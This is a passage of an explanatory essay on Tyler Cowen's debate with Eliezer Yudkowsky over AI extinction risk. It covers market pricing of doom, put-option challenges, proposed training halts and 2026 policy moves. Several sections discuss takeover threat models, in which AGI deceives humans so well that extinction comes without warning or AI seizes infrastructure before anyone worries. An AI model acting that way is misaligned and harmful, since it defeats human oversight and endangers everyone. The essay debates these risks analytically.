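where *μ* is the stock's expected yearly return, *r* the return on safe bonds, *η* the investor's dislike of risk and *σ* the stock's volatility. With returns of 7 and 3 percent, a volatility of 20 percent and an *η* of 2, the answer is half. The chance that everyone will die does not appear in the formula. It gives the investor a reason to save less and spend more now, but not to short the stock, which makes sense only if *μ* falls below *r*. So the argument between Cowen and the worriers is really about whether stocks would do badly before the end.

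### Would the market see it coming?

Yudkowsky had given his own answer in January 2023, during an online argument about why interest rates were not higher if investors expected AI to transform or end the world. He argued that traders who see something coming make money when everyone else comes to agree. This happens after a pandemic starts, when the doubters notice and prices move, but if AI kills everyone, nobody is left to agree. He imagined a trader who suspects the end is near and thinks, "If you're right, you're dead and not paid". A trader who is wrong gets fired. He concluded that even an investor who knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030 would have no direct way to profit from it over the next two years.

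He accepted that investors could sometimes profit from a disaster the market had missed, and mentioned someone who had done very well by betting on turbulence before COVID. His argument therefore depends on people failing to recognise the danger until it is too late. Another participant replied that faster growth might well come with AI-assisted terrorism or war before any final catastrophe, in which case traders could profit.

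At a conference in Berkeley, "doomsters" insisted to Cowen that the end would come without warning because AGI would be so good at deception. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that if markets won't fall even partly in advance, then the doomsters are predicting that neither new events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors. He asked why they are convinced now if the next 20 years of evidence won't convince anyone else. To people who said they would have no use for the profits from betting on doom, he answered that they could send the money to Somalia and relieve suffering there for a few years.

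This is a good objection to anyone who claims to see clear signs of doom that everyone else will miss. But it assumes that an investor who becomes worried will sell. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of making companies enormously profitable might still want to own those companies, because the shares will be valuable in every future where the investor survives. The worriers' ideas could therefore spread widely without pushing prices down.

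A direct bet can avoid the problem if the pessimist gets paid first. Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017 with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. In effect, he took a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent real interest, which he would never have to repay if he was right. Such bets are hard to make on a large scale because the lender has to trust someone to repay a debt that they expect to die before it is due.

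### The challenge of August 2026

Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), again without naming Yudkowsky. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers argued that shorting would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died.

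Cowen replied that the worriers could keep their stocks and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that were seriously "out of the money". A put is a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price until a given date, and it is out of the money when that price is below the current one. Such a put costs little and pays only if the market falls a long way. Cowen thought that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios included "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" at which the owner could cash in. If no crash came, the owner would have bought unnecessary insurance. He took the worriers' reluctance as a sign that, deep down, they did not expect things to be so bad.

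This proposal is better than shorting because the buyer can lose only the price of the puts. Suppose an index stands at $100, and a one-year put with a fixed price of $60 costs $1. An investor who spends $5,000 gets 5,000 puts. If the index falls to $40, each is worth $20, for a total of $100,000. If the market booms, the investor loses the $5,000 but gains on everything else.

At that price, the puts are a bargain only if the chance of such a crash is above 5 percent a year. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction over 20 years, with a crash coming first half the time, thinks AI adds only about 0.25 percentage points a year to the chance of a crash. That person can decline the puts and still be sincere. On the same assumption about crashes, someone almost certain of extinction within 20 years would add about 2.5 points a year. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder for people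 like Yudkowsky to dismiss, unless they expect extinction to come without warning.

One critic on Twitter expected no warning, and said that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry about a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that the critic was a human already worrying about one. He found it absurd, though not strictly contradictory, for the critic to foresee the danger but expect nobody else to notice it as cyberattacks and other problems multiplied.

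He also answered Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast linked to effective altruism. Cowen wrote that if the worriers cannot tell which stocks to short, the risk must not be very systemic, and that if they are unsure about timing, they can buy shorter contracts instead of ten-year ones. Buying a new put every year gets around the lack of a 20-year put, but at $5,000 a year it costs $100,000 over 20 years. Cowen added that if the world ends suddenly, people who bought puts out of their savings will not have consumed any less. That is true only if they would otherwise have left the money in savings, but under the portfolio model, people who expect to die soon should spend more now.

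Cowen's case is strongest against scenarios like Carlsmith's, in which AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage before they take over. Carlsmith compares that to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Investors would surely notice, although even that much damage might not crash a booming market. Cowen's case is weakest against the instant extinction that Yudkowsky sketched on Bankless. The Sable story in Yudkowsky's book falls in between, since its pandemic would leave some time to sell.

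The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the challenge on 10 September 2026 in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He reported that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which he didn't. Some recommended buying a lot of out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a long way. Yglesias explained that the worriers believe both that AI will transform the world and that it might kill everyone, but that the first belief matters more to an investor, so the opposite of their view in financial terms is "it's all a bubble".

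Yglesias predicted that this would not satisfy Cowen, who had already dismissed long positions as "easy bets" because their owners can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. That is a fair criticism of owning an index fund, but out-of-the-money calls expire worthless if the boom doesn't arrive, so people who buy them are risking money on their belief that AI will be extremely powerful. However, an optimist who thinks AI will be powerful and safe has the same reason to buy them, and Yglesias conceded that it was "a little embarrassing" for the worriers that their view was not easier to tell apart from optimism.

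## What did Cowen say about an international shutdown and the 2025 book?

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article of 29 March 2023 in response to an open letter in which Elon Musk and thousands of others asked AI companies to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

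### What Yudkowsky wants governments to do

Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Companies would shut down their large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a fixed cap would let developers do the equivalent of 32 times as much training after five years.

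Yudkowsky wanted countries to reach agreements immediately to keep the work from moving abroad, and to track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to fear a breach of the halt more than a war between nations, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He preferred to exempt AI that learns only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

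This was not a call for nuclear strikes, though some readers took it as one. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a government threatens to bomb a data centre so that nobody builds it. Still, the demand goes beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, because the country under attack might never have signed the treaty. Defenders of the article mentioned Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. Unlike China, though, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

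The 2025 book sets a much lower threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 unless an international body monitored them, as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Eight such chips fit in a single server, while the largest AI companies use hundreds of thousands. They would also still threaten to bomb unregistered data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

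In the month the book came out, MIRI (2025) considered a compromise that would let one international project build advanced AI under tight controls and ban all other development. It concluded that by far the most likely result was still that everyone dies. Who runs the project matters little if nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals.

### Cowen's reactions to the article and the book

Cowen does not seem to have published a reply to the article's demands or a review of the book. In his one reported comment on the article, according to Mowshowitz, Cowen took Yudkowsky's attempt to speak so openly as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent, and said people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz replied that if high intelligence means hiding one's true beliefs, Cowen should consider what that implies about highly intelligent AIs.

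Cowen may have been making a serious point against Yudkowsky's assumption that intelligence brings power, since a very clever man had written an article that many readers found easy to dismiss. But this is weak evidence about superintelligence, which by definition would also be better than people at persuasion.

Cowen was even less direct about the book. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Mowshowitz's first collection of responses, included the economists Ben Bernanke and Robin Hanson but not Cowen. Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, praised the book as "clearly written and compelling", and Hanson attacked it. The follow-up, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that Cowen had not reviewed the book himself but had linked to negative reviews and comments in a post of assorted links, without naming the book.

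One of the reviews was *More Was Possible* by Clara Collier, who found the book "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writing. She thought the book's argument needed AI to make a sudden leap in ability, and that gradual progress would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. Another was by Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, who criticised the comparisons with evolution and thought the proposed ban was unlikely to happen and distracted from more useful measures.

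Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the book does not depend on a sudden leap, and that even what people call slow progress would probably take AI from roughly human ability to something far stronger in years rather than decades. He also rejected the charge, which he attributed to both Cowen and Collier, that the book's arguments were outdated. Like the critics, he did not endorse the ban, but he thought that authors who believe only a ban will work should say so.

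Cowen's links show that he thought poorly of the book, but not which objections he accepts. He may not agree with MacAskill or Collier about much else. For his own case against stopping AI, readers have to rely on what he wrote about pauses in general, mostly in the spring of 2023.

### Would a halt be desirable?

In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, Cowen (2024) wrote that the petition for a six-month pause "was a bad idea, and got nowhere". These are separate criticisms, because governments might all reject a good proposal for a halt, or adopt a bad one in a panic. Only the first criticism, that the pause was a bad idea, is a reason to oppose a halt that has a real chance of happening.

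In his March 2023 essay, Cowen argued that there was no safe status quo to protect. He wrote that most Americans had lived their whole lives with American dominance over much of the world and without radical technological change. He thought AI was about to bring such change, and that war in Ukraine or over Taiwan might end American dominance. The useful question, in his view, was therefore whether "we at least get something for our trouble". He thought AI offered cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership.

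Cowen imagined a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answered that people face radical uncertainty whether or not they go ahead with AI. Mowshowitz objected to boarding an unsafe plane. Changes at home don't make the plane safer, and someone who has to leave can still wait for a better one.

Cowen's argument is also partly circular. He expected technological stasis to end mainly because of AI, which a halt would stop. Biomedicine and the decline of American power might still bring upheaval, but they would not bring the danger that worries Yudkowsky. To justify going ahead with AI on these grounds, Cowen would need to show that it reduces other risks by more than the risk it adds.

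His argument about China is stronger. He asked why Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Mowshowitz replied that one has to compare the risks under American and Chinese development. Let *a* be the chance of extinction if America leads, *c* the chance if China leads, and *s* the chance that an attempt at a worldwide halt succeeds. Suppose that success removes the danger and failure hands China the lead. Trying for a halt then reduces the risk of extinction if

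(1 − *s*) × *c* < *a*.

If the risk is 10 percent under American leadership and 15 percent under Chinese leadership, attempting a treaty is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If the risks are 95 and 99 percent, the chance only has to be just over 4 percent. So someone with Yudkowsky's estimates can reasonably pursue a very unlikely treaty, while someone who considers AI fairly safe should worry more about losing the lead.

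The formula covers only extinction, but Cowen cares about more than that. In February 2026 he was a guest on a podcast hosted by two former White House national security officials. In that episode, *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026), he said that the smartest AIs were "very western", and that this was arguably the biggest soft-power win in human history. If AI systems keep the values of the culture that trains them, it matters a lot who builds the best ones. In TIME, Yudkowsky called superhuman AI a technology that "can have no true owner". On his view, we can learn little from the Western manners of today's models about what a superintelligence would want, and neither country can win the race.

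Cowen also asked what kind of civilisation "turns away from the challenge" of dealing with more intelligence. He suspected that a society without the confidence to face it might perish anyway. Scott Alexander replied that American society is already good at blocking innovation. If so, stopping AI would not be an unusual loss of nerve. Cowen could answer that a country that has blocked too much should not also block the most valuable technology. But his question assumes that more intelligence would be good for the people who receive it, which Yudkowsky denies. Refusing a technology also doesn't have to show a lack of confidence, since a confident country can refuse to develop new biological weapons.

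### What would a pause do in practice?

Five days after the TIME article, *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (Cowen, 2023) argued against the letter calling for a six-month pause. Cowen wrote that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage national security and drive talent away from some of America's most innovative companies. He argued that even a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress, who might extend it indefinitely, and he asked what proof would allow work to resume.

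Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023) presented more of Cowen's Bloomberg argument. He argued that if America paused, allies such as Israel and Japan might build their own models, so more countries would have the technology. A six-month pause would also do more harm to a small company with nothing yet to sell than to an established one. That small company might have the best safety methods, or its AI might be the one that would help cure cancer.

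A colleague at Bloomberg Opinion quoted another of Cowen's examples in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). Cowen doubted that people would have learned much if everyone had stopped developing social media for six months in 2006 to consider its possible harms, since people still dispute what those harms are.

These are good objections to a short pause by American companies, and Yudkowsky agreed that six months would achieve very little. They are weaker against his own proposal of a worldwide ban, under which Israel and Japan could not take over the work and established companies could not use the time to extend their lead. The question about proof still applies. Yudkowsky suggested that the research might take 30 years, but the article set no test that governments could use to judge when it had succeeded.

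Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described a compromise, a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous. Alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on, so a six-month pause at that point would be more useful than an immediate one, but someone has to recognise the right moment. If Cowen is right that nobody can foresee what AI will do, governments could easily pause too early or too late.

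In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later started an AI-focused hedge fund, rejected both "shut it all down" and "just go for it". He compared them to the COVID camps that wanted permanent lockdown or no restrictions at all. He proposed an emergency programme for alignment research, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up vaccines. Cowen had already funded some alignment work, so he could support this without giving up much of his position. Yudkowsky would say that no amount of money makes it safe to keep building AI in the meantime.

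In his EconTalk interview of May 2023, Cowen also objected that people worried about AI would hand the state too much power. Yudkowsky's proposals give him good reason to object, since officials would need to know who owns advanced chips and how they use them, and to keep that authority for decades. Mowshowitz replied that every law ultimately depends on force, and he believed governments could limit large training runs without creating a "dystopian nightmare". That is plausible for the giant clusters Yudkowsky singled out in TIME, which few organisations can afford, but less so for the book's limit of eight chips, which would bring universities and small companies under international monitoring.

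Developing AI could also make the state more powerful. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be "the most powerful weapon man has ever created", and governments rarely leave such weapons in private hands. So Cowen would have to compare the power a ban would give officials with the power AI would give them.

### Could governments agree to stop?

In March 2023, Cowen did not think "any international cooperation options are on the table". He noted that countries could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

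Yudkowsky was hardly more hopeful. Kraus recounts that a year before the TIME article, he announced in an ostensible April Fool's joke that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. In the article, he wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened. He and Cowen therefore disagree much more about whether anyone should work for a halt than about whether one is likely.

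Mowshowitz was more optimistic about China than most people he spoke to. He argued that a deal would serve both China's national interest and its Communist Party's, and he found it odd to assume that China would sabotage a deal that America was willing to make sacrifices for. He was assuming that Chinese leaders would come to see the danger as he did. If they didn't, they might treat American restraint as an opportunity.

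The history of arms control supports both sides to some extent. BusinessWorld's columnist thought Yudkowsky's freeze was about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets never stopped their research. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, so Cowen was too sweeping if he meant that rivals cannot cooperate on dangerous technology at all. But a treaty that sometimes fails can still make nuclear war less likely, whereas on Yudkowsky's account a single successful violator of an AI freeze would kill everyone.

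### What changed in 2026

By September 2026, some AI executives whose work a shutdown would stop were calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI's growth as a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or "a strategic retreat". That suspicion is close to Cowen's earlier worry that a pause would protect the established companies.

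Amodei outlined legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

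On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Both plans fall short of the ban Yudkowsky wants. Amodei's longest wait is half as long as the pause Yudkowsky dismissed in 2023, and Burnham's principles would let countries keep building stronger AI as long as humans supervised it. MIRI expects even a single, tightly controlled project to end in extinction, so it has no reason to think disclosure and outside checks would be enough. The plans could still make a later halt easier, because a government that can inspect AI companies and block a training run already has some of the powers it would need.

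Cowen's claim about cooperation has held up as a forecast about a worldwide ban. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and Amodei proposes legislation, which would not by itself bind China. The claim looks too strong now if Cowen meant that governments would not even discuss common rules.

Cowen's latest statements date from August 2026, before Amodei's call. In his Free Press column on how little could stop AI, published around the start of the month, he wrote that he saw a clear path for further progress. An AI-focused hedge fund had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and he thought one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt. But Amazon and Google had kept growing after the dot-com crash, and he expected AI to do the same. On his blog that month, he was still challenging the worriers to buy put options.
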